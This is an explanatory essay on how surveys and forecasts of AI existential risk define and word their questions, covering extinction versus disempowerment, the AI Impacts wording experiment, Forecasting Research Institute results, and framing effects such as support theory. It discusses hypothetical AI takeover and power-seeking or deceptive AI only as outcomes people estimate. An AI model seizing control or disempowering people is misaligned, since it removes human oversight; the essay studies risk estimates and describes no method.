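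The end point is a population "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which Kulveit and colleagues call an existential catastrophe. They distinguish two versions of the economic change. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. In relative disempowerment, GDP booms and people stay rich, perhaps through a universal basic income, but their share of economic influence shrinks toward zero. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential.

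Gradual disempowerment is difficult to forecast because it has no obvious date. Two forecasters could agree on how much of the economy AI will run in 2050 and still disagree about whether people will have lost control by then. They could also disagree about whether the process will ever be completed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Someone who expects a political backlash or an economic crisis to interrupt that progress could accept that AI can gradually disempower people and still think permanent disempowerment unlikely.

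### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. To do this, it had to turn some of these ideas into a question that people could forecast. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. The 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put it above 10%. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and by video call, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

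The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which could happen in two ways:

- World GDP stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least a million years without a break, starting before 2100.

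The GDP test is far stricter than it may look. One skeptic calculated that it required a fall of more than 99%, which suggested that at least 85% of people would be dead, and then lowered their risk estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had earlier raised it from 0.1%, partly on realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came a century or two later. Other considerations also played a part, but both revisions came partly from careful thought about what the question meant after first answering it.

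The definition also leaves out the futures that worry many AI safety researchers most. An AI that took over and kept some people alive would probably pursue economic growth, so this outcome would easily pass the GDP test. One concerned participant lowered their estimate of catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive, which they tentatively put at 10%. Their estimate of the chance of AI takeover may not have fallen. An AI safety researcher who read the results thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to expect from AI takeover. The organizers replied that they had wanted something closer to Ord's definition but could not find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential.

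The table applies four definitions to the difficult cases.

| Future | Extinction | Disempowerment | Loss of most expected value | Institute's 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans die, and AI successors flourish | yes | yes | probably not | yes |
| AI runs the world, and people live comfortably | no | yes | depends on what AI does with its power | no |
| A brutal human dictatorship lasts forever | no | unclear | yes | no, unless the economy or population collapses |
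| People choose to hand control to AI, and survive | no | unclear | depends on how well it goes | no |
| Half a million people survive in poverty for a million years | no | not necessarily | yes | yes |

As the one exception to the first row, the Institute would not have counted it as a catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital beings.

### Why the two groups moved closer together

At the start, the median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was 0.10% among skeptics and 25% among concerned participants. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the reaction of politicians and the public to AI that spring, rather than anything the skeptics had told them.

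The groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues, at a participant's suggestion, asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI. The outcomes were extinction, a fall in the human population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low well-being, meaning that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The actual median country, Bolivia, scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022.) The skeptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of these would happen within the next 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

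Both the outcome and the time horizon had changed, but participants also gave figures for the wider set of outcomes by 2100, so we can examine each change separately.

| AI causes | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 points |
| Death of over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 points |
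| Any of the wider set of outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |

Widening the set of outcomes cut the ratio between the groups' forecasts from 167 to less than 5, but increased the difference from 20 percentage points to 27. Only the longer horizon brought the forecasts closer by both measures. Nobody forecast the narrow outcome over 1,000 years, so we can't tell what effect the longer horizon would have had on its own.

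The wider question brought the ratio down mainly because it included very low well-being. The skeptics gave a 6.5% chance that AI would cause this by 2100 without extinction or a halving of the population, adding together their medians for the two ways it could happen. The concerned group's figure was 3%. Perhaps they thought few people would survive if AI went badly wrong. The median probability that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and about 0.02% among the skeptics.

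The groups differ just as much on timing. The concerned group gave a 3% chance that one of the bad outcomes would happen between 2100 and 2200, and 1% for the eight centuries after that. The skeptics gave 12% and 20%. (These figures don't add up exactly to the 1,000-year totals because they are medians.) The skeptics expect serious harm to come later and to leave survivors, so their 0.12% for existential catastrophe by 2100 doesn't mean they think AI is harmless. The groups have similar 1,000-year totals but disagree about what will happen in the lifetimes of people now alive, which is what most listeners want to know.

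The organizers picked participants for their opposite views on extinction or existential catastrophe by 2100, so we should also expect the two groups to differ less on almost any other question, even a closely related one. The 30% and 40% are also very rough, because each group had 11 people and the forecasts reach to the year 3023.

Neither the main question nor the wider one includes comfortable disempowerment. In the wider survey, an AI-run world would belong in the best category if people rated their lives above 8 out of 10.

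### When AI takes over

To address control directly, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in what year, if ever, they would agree that "AI has displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens" and is at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never".

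Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain. The skeptics expected very capable AI to exist for a long time without being in charge. They argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

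The concerned group also seems to have distinguished displacement from catastrophe. Their median date for displacement was 2045, but their median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. They apparently expected most kinds of displacement to leave humanity alive and its economy intact, at least until 2100, though the two medians may come from different people.

Some participants said that displacement wouldn't necessarily be bad, so we can't infer from the dates how likely they thought a harmful takeover was. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that its definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. A future in which people freely chose to follow AI systems' advice could meet the definition, and it is unclear how to apply it if people gradually merged with machines.

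### One person, several figures

In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano published separate estimates for different outcomes because people kept misreading a single estimate. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

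These events overlap. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists the parts of each estimate, so we can reconstruct how the 46% divides.

| How the future goes wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most humans don't die within the ten years | 11% |
| Most humans die without an AI takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
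| Something else goes irreversibly wrong, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

A journalist could defensibly report Christiano's "p(doom)" as 20%, 22% or 46%, or as 11% if counting only deaths from an AI takeover. Christiano's probability of extinction over the ten years must be below 20%, because that figure covers any outcome in which most humans die, and "most" means more than half. In over half of the futures that Christiano considers ruined, most people are still alive at the end of the ten years.

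Christiano warned readers to treat the estimates as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that an answer of 50% one day might be 33% or 66% on another. The 20% for mass death and the 22% for takeover are therefore practically the same. But the 46% covers every outcome in the other two estimates and more, so it should be the highest however pessimistic Christiano feels on a given day.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has estimated about a 12% chance of doom and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. Extinction therefore makes up at least three-quarters of his doom estimate, while the death of most humans makes up only 43% of Christiano's. There is no standard ratio for converting one kind of estimate into the other.

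### Extinction and disempowerment in one question

In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organizers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

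Most people who attend such a meeting already think the risk is serious, so these figures don't represent AI experts in general. The figures also aren't strictly estimates of AI risk, because the question didn't mention AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about, and had in mind dangers such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed.

Respondents also had different ideas of disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future in which people deliberately empowered AI successors that kept many human values as disempowerment. Another wouldn't count any future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third wondered how much control most people have even now over how they spend their time. The median of 25% therefore combines answers about different outcomes, although the question was worded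 the same way for each respondent.

The 25% estimate also doesn't show how much of the risk is extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. If we split the 25% in the same proportion as Christiano's figures, extinction would account for less than 11 percentage points. With Buterin's proportion, it would account for about 19 or more.

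In the small Effective Altruism Forum poll, about 80% of respondents didn't count disempowerment as doom, but there were separate questions about mass death and disempowerment. Assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives, the median estimate was 15% for mass loss of life and also 15% for disempowerment without mass loss of life. Counting disempowerment as doom would have roughly doubled the typical estimate, though only 12 people answered the first question and at most seven answered the second. The poll's creator gave 15% for mass death and 60% for disempowerment without it, so counting disempowerment raises their estimate of doom from 15% to 75%.

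No larger survey seems to have asked the same people about extinction and disempowerment separately. The best-known survey of AI researchers combines them in one phrase, as the summit's organizers did, and the Institute's 2023 survey had no category for outcomes in which people survive in comfort but without control. A randomized experiment could ask one group to estimate the probability of extinction, a second the probability of disempowerment without extinction, and a third the probability of either outcome. If respondents were consistent, the first two groups' mean estimates would add up to the third's, apart from chance differences. A much larger sum would suggest that people who see the combined phrase think mainly of one outcome.

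## The causal phrase in surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers randomly assigned respondents to different versions of one question. The versions named different causes for the same outcome, which combined extinction and disempowerment. Researchers gave higher probabilities when the question named a narrower cause, which is the opposite of what consistent respondents would do.

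### The survey and its three wordings

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, surveyed people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who responded, about 15% of those contacted. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to take part. The group also tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered.

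Near the end of the survey, each respondent saw one of three wordings of a question. About half saw the general wording, which asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A quarter saw the control wording, which replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Another quarter saw the 100-year wording, which added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general wording.

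The table also shows results from a similar but smaller 2022 survey, which didn't include the 100-year wording. The last column gives the share of respondents who put the probability at 10% or higher, as reported in the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

| Wording | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
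| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points | 47% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 points | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 41% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 points | |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 points | |

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

The general wording covers every way progress in AI could cause the outcome, including an AI system that escapes control, a war fought with AI weapons, or a plague that terrorists designed with AI's help. The control wording seems to cover only outcomes that result from people's inability to control AI. Its probability should therefore be the same or lower, yet its median estimate was twice as high in both years.

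The means for the general and control wordings in 2023 differ by 3.2 percentage points. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The standard error of a difference between two means is √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂), where SD is each group's standard deviation and n is its size. Here it is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true difference is 0.9 to 5.5 points.

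The 2022 gap was 4.8 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. Combining the two years, with more weight on the more precise result, gives a gap of 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The effect is probably real, but small compared with the disagreement among researchers who saw the same wording.

The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, with a standard error of 1.1. A lower mean is expected, since the risk within 100 years can't exceed the risk over all time, but chance could explain the whole difference. The 100-year mean is 89% of the general one, perhaps because researchers think most of the danger lies in the next century, or because many already had roughly a century in mind when they read the general wording.

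This is hard to check against the researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, because those forecasts depended on the wording far more than the risk estimates did. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116, seven years before the 100-year limit runs out. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the 69-year gap. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption when answering about tasks, and had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering about all occupations, so the change from "task" to "occupation" may not explain the whole gap.

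### Why a narrower cause might seem more likely

In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Their best-known example describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. Most people rank "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", although the first statement can be true only if the second is.

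Another of their experiments is closer to the AI survey, because the respondents were professional forecasters and each saw only one version. In 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be suspended. Estimates for both events together were typically more than three times as high.

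Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge probability partly by how coherent a story is. A break in relations is hard to picture without a stated reason, and the invasion supplies one. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may likewise make extinction easier to picture, because it suggests how AI could cause it. A researcher who reads the general wording has to think of a way for AI progress to end humanity, and may answer 1% after failing to find a convincing one.

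This explanation fits the results, but the control wording may also have changed how people read the question. Some may have read it as a conditional question about how likely extinction is *if* people can't control AI. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 50% chance that this would lead to extinction or disempowerment. The researcher would answer 10% if they read the question as AI Impacts meant it, but 50% if they read it as conditional. If only one respondent in twelve misread the question this way and answered 40 points too high, that would account for the whole 3.2-point gap.

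The control wording may also have drawn more attention to disempowerment. Permanent inability to control AI is nearly a form of permanent disempowerment, so the cause in this question nearly guarantees part of the outcome. A researcher who thought mainly of extinction when reading about "AI advances" might think of survival under AI rule when reading about control. AI Impacts acknowledges that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, and that it is unclear how much probability respondents assigned to each.

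The control wording may not even be narrower. If people deploy an AI system they know to be unsafe and it kills everyone, someone could blame the human failure to control it and deny that "AI advances" were the cause. This reading seems strained, because the disaster couldn't have happened without the advances, but the survey gave respondents no rule for choosing among several causes.

People's tendency to answer in round numbers explains the doubling of the median. Few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so a rise from 47% to 51% in the share of respondents answering 10% or higher moves the median from 5% to 10%. If about ten of the 661 people who saw the control wording had answered 5% instead of 10%, both medians would probably have been 5%.

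The 100-year wording shows how misleading it can be to compare only medians. It reduced the share of people who answered 10% or higher by about 6 points but left the median at 5%. The control wording increased that share by 4 points, a slightly smaller change, yet judging by medians, it had a large effect and the time limit had none.

Round numbers can't explain the difference in means, though, or why the control wording also raised the answers of the more worried researchers. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points under the general wording and 29 under the control wording. Since the bottom of each range must lie between zero and the median, the top was at most 24% for the general wording and at least 29% for the control wording.

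In a further experiment, researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by asking one group about "future AI advances, including advances that humans are unable to control", which mentions the mechanism without excluding other causes. If mentioning control raises estimates, this group's estimates should be at least as high as those of people who see the control wording. If people give high estimates under the control wording because they read it as a conditional question, the new wording should remove much of the gap.

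### Criticism of the survey

In January 2024, many headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That was the median for the general wording, which also mentioned disempowerment, which the headlines left out. Headlines based on the control wording in the same survey could have reported 10%.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from AI researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that required respondents to assume machines will one day outperform people at every task. The survey's question about the good and bad effects of such machines includes that assumption, but the three extinction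 wordings don't. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part and complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The control wording adds a little detail about the mechanism, and the researchers who saw it gave higher estimates. Asking about mechanisms may still be a good idea, but the effect on estimates could go either way. A more detailed question could lower them if it made people think about the obstacles, or raise them if it only supplied a vivid story.

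Other critics focused on who took part. AI Impacts has received funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, and Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to answer because they get less email. Grace and colleagues found some evidence for this, as authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But among those who did take part, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants.

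Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The AI Impacts FAQ responds to the charge of bias in more detail. About 95% of people who started the survey finished it, so the extinction questions didn't drive many away. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the same as for the general wording, and 9% among those who had thought about it a lot.

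These checks make it unlikely that an excess of worried researchers produced the 5% median. They don't rule out Dietterich's objection that the questions themselves suggest danger, because someone who had never considered extinction could be especially open to that suggestion. The comparison between wordings is more reliable. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random after people had decided to take part, so any excess of worried or junior researchers should affect all three groups about equally.

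AI Impacts also draws a stronger conclusion from the three wordings together. It argues that if the median is at least 5% for a narrower question, such as one limited to 100 years or to loss of control, then the median for AI risk in general must be at least 5% too. This would be valid if respondents were consistent. But the same reasoning applied to the control wording's 10% would make the median for AI risk in general at least 10%, and it was 5% when AI Impacts asked about that directly. Because the answers break the rule the argument relies on, we can't use the narrower questions to establish a minimum for the broader one. The three medians are still good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, since all are 5% or higher, but the survey is less useful for deciding whether they think the risk is 5% or 10%.

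### Asking safety researchers what could have prevented it

Surveys of AI safety researchers have used different causal phrases. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended in the second. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports median answers of 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

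The question about too little research concerns what would have happened if humanity had done more. A safety researcher who thinks that nobody could ever make a superintelligent system reliable, even with unlimited money and time, might give 90% for AI that goes against its deployers' intentions and close to 0% for too little research, because more research wouldn't have helped. Someone who thinks the technical problem is solvable but neglected would give similar answers to both questions. Taken at face value, the medians suggest that respondents thought more research could prevent roughly two-thirds of the risk from AI that goes against its deployers' intentions, though a ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what any individual respondent believed.

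Unlike the control wording in the AI Impacts survey, the research question doesn't describe a subset of the broader-sounding one. Safety research might also prevent disasters in which AI does exactly what its deployers want, for example by making it harder to build weapons with AI. The 10-point gap is therefore no sign of inconsistency, and a gap in the other direction wouldn't have been either. Bensinger's respondents also saw both questions together, so they could make their answers fit, whereas each AI researcher saw only one wording.

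Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett used an even broader causal rule in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). They asked researchers in AI safety and governance about existential catastrophes that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This is a form of counterfactual, or but-for, attribution, like the rule in the invented four-route example that assigned a catastrophe to AI if it would not have happened without AI. A war over chip factories would count if better AI policy could have prevented it. So would a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it permanently falls far short of its potential.

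Read literally, the definition could even count disasters in which AI played no part. If a natural pandemic killed nearly everyone, but a well-designed AI system could have found a vaccine in time to stop it, the catastrophe would meet the definition because humanity could have avoided it by developing AI differently. Hardly anyone would describe it as "future AI advances causing human extinction". To exclude it, the rule would have to compare the disaster with a world that had no advanced AI, instead of one with better AI.

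Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked respondents to suppose that such a catastrophe had occurred and to divide the probability among several scenarios, including a takeover by a superintelligent system, slower losses of control, war and deliberate misuse. No scenario dominated, and respondents disagreed a great deal. A question limited to one route would therefore leave out a substantial part of what worried even these specialists, many of whom are associated with fears of an AI takeover.

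We can't infer from the safety researchers' answers how AI researchers in general would respond to the same causal phrases. A commenter on Bensinger's results noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower estimates for somewhat similar questions. Those surveys differed in their participants, their definitions of the outcome, and the causes they named.

### The general wording in later surveys

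In 2026 two more surveys used the general wording or something close to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from the audience before the Harvard talk, compared with 16.2% from the AI researchers. The causal phrase was almost the same, so most of this 34-point gap must come from other differences between the audience and researcher surveys, including the more than two years between them.

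In November 2026, Kauk gave 241 language models the exact general wording. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' median for the control wording. The models also had to choose the most likely primary cause from a list of four. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organizational failures in about 1%, and malicious use in almost none.

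The models' answer to the general question matches the researchers' median answer to the control question, at 10%. This is weak evidence that the models treated the general question as one about control, because the researchers' median could easily have been 5%. The models' mean of 10.2% is also far below the researchers' mean of 19.4% for the control wording. The models may instead have been repeating published estimates, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

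The models' prompt also contained more information than the AI researchers received. It listed the causes with definitions and examples, including deceptive and power-seeking AI, before the model gave a probability. If a vivid mechanism raises human estimates, such a list might raise a model's estimate too. The definitions also overlap, since "AI race" included companies or armies that hand control to AI under competitive pressure, which is much like the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A model that predicted this outcome could reasonably have attributed it to either competitive pressure or loss of control.

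Each answer named only the most likely cause, so the 88% isn't the share of the risk that the models assigned to loss of control. A model that assigned 40% of the risk to loss of control and 20% to each of the other three causes would have given the same answer as a model that assigned all of it to loss of control.

Kauk used only one prompt and suggests varying the wording in future work. The effect of the causal phrase would be easier to measure in the models than in people, because the models' estimates vary much less. With a standard deviation of 4.6 points and two groups of 241 answers, the difference between the group means would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. Such a test would easily detect an effect as large as the researchers' 3.2 points, but language models may not respond to the phrase as AI researchers do.

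## Answer options, scales and comparison figures

Naming loss of control as the cause raised AI researchers' mean estimate by about 3 points, but the two wordings may not have described the same event. Varying the answer format is a cleaner test, because the event stays the same whether people answer in percentages, in odds or by choosing a range.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. In a follow-up, the Institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance, after showing them ten known probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

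| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a population of eight billion, a 2% chance that everyone dies means an expected 160 million deaths, while a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. A government that weighed costs against benefits would spend very different sums on the two risks. Yet the drop from the first to the second is only about 2 percentage points, which is smaller than the effect of the control wording on AI researchers' answers.

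The Institute changed the answer format and the examples at the same time, so the design can't separate the effect of using odds from that of the examples. Separating them would take four groups, using each format with and without examples. Either explanation is plausible. People often hear odds in connection with lotteries and percentages in connection with elections, so the format alone might suggest how big a number should be. But the respondents could also use tiny percentages, since their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001%.

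Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, described a further test in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the Institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest figure that remained, which suggests that the examples influence answers. These respondents may have chosen the lowest figure to say "very unlikely", in which case we can't tell from their answers whether they meant one in a thousand or one in a billion.

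Both sets of answers are hard to take literally. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on a podcast that she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Some people evidently use such percentages to mean "unlikely". But 1 in 15 million is implausibly low for extinction from any cause. Mammal species typically last about a million years, and at that rate the chance of humans dying out between 2022 and 2100 would be about 1 in 13,000, before counting nuclear weapons or AI.

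The percentage answers are at least repeatable. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an online survey of 395 people in the United States, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years. Its median for 500 years was 20%, close to the 23% that a constant risk of 5% a century would produce. However, a second survey in the same format would repeat any bias the format causes, so the agreement between the surveys is no evidence that 5% is right.

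Comparison figures can also raise an estimate, and sometimes make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer to one question, but it shows how researchers can test question formats on rare events with known frequencies. Karger said that in early results from a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate answers than others. Researchers can't check answers about extinction this way, so they would have to assume that a format that works for bee stings also works for extinction.

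### Lists of outcomes

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers an explanation of why people give different probabilities to different descriptions of one event. In this theory, people judge how strongly the evidence supports each description, and the probability they give to A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) is the support for description A. "Unpacking" a description means listing some of the possibilities it covers. This usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes the listed ones more prominent. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning or any other accident" therefore seems more likely than "death from an accident". Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

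This affects experts too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. A randomly chosen half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis and two other diagnoses. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. In the theory's terms, naming three more diagnoses multiplied the support for everything except gastroenteritis by about 2.4.

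In another of their experiments, 52 expert physicians considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in the hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four outcomes covered every possibility, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When one group of medical students estimated the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay and another estimated the probability that he would die during it, the two averages added up to 99%. So people overestimate an outcome when the question leaves several alternatives unnamed, rather than exaggerating whatever a question asks about.

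A related bias depends on the number of options. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), proposes that people start by dividing the probability equally among the options and then don't adjust far enough toward what they believe. Ding and Feldman (2025) give an example in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from 1/2, while people asked for the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday may think of seven and start from 1/7. In an experiment with 603 Americans, Ding and Feldman mostly replicated an earlier study of this effect, but found it weaker and less consistent across scenarios.

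These findings bear on a question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst option was 9%, from 2,704 answers. Most of these respondents also answered one of the survey's three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, which had means of 14.4% to 19.4%.

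Support theory predicts a gap in this direction, because the five-option question lists four alternatives to the worst outcome and the direct questions list none. Support for everything else would have to nearly double to bring the general wording's 16.2% down to 9%, a smaller change than among the doctors. The equal-split bias would work in the same direction, since its starting point is 20% with five options and 50% for a yes-or-no question. If researchers believed the risk was 5.5% and their answers moved 24% of the way toward the starting point, they would answer 9% with five options and 16.2% when asked directly.

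That calculation fits 2023 exactly because it has two adjustable numbers and only two results to match. It fits the 2022 survey less well. The five-option mean that year was 14% and the mean for the general wording was 15.7%. Matching those figures would require a belief of about 14% and a pull of only 6%, and it is hard to see why the pull would quadruple in a year. The 2022 figure for the general wording has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the gap that year may have been larger than it looks. Still, if the format alone explained the gap, it should have been similar in both years.

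The median answer in 2023 was 5% for both the five-option question and the general wording, so the format seems to have mattered mainly for high answers. A researcher who has no idea whether AI will end humanity might answer 50% to a direct question, but giving 50% to the worst of five outcomes would leave only 50% for the other four.

The questions also covered different events. The five-option question is conditional on machines surpassing people at every task. A researcher who gives such machines an 80% chance of existing, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if they do, should answer 10% under that condition and about 8% without it. "Extremely bad" could also include disasters less severe than extinction or disempowerment. Both differences should have raised the five-option answers, but those answers were lower, so the effect of the format could be larger than the 7-point gap. But some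 researchers may have considered disempowerment bad but not extremely bad, which would lower their five-option answers without any framing effect.

### Anchoring on published estimates

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates toward a number they have recently seen. The 2022 tournament gave participants background reading on AI that listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others took the 10% figures as the most pessimistic respectable view and didn't want to go higher.

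The evidence for this suspicion is mixed. According to Rodriguez and Harris' interview, AI experts began with a median of 6% for extinction from AI by 2100, close to the most common figure on the list, but finished at 3%. Superforecasters had the same reading material and went from 0.5% to 0.38%. If the list pulled everyone toward 5%, it had little effect on the superforecasters. They may be better at resisting anchors, or may have noticed that several of the estimates came from people with similar views. The tournament had no group that forecast without seeing the list, so we can't measure its effect.

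Someone who knows little about AI has good reason to move their estimate toward 5% after learning that several specialists say 5%. It would be a mistake to move just as far toward a number the organizers had picked at random. But even when deferring to published estimates is sensible, it makes surveys less independent. If respondents have read that earlier surveys found 5%, another median of 5% partly reflects those surveys and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

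### The Harvard survey

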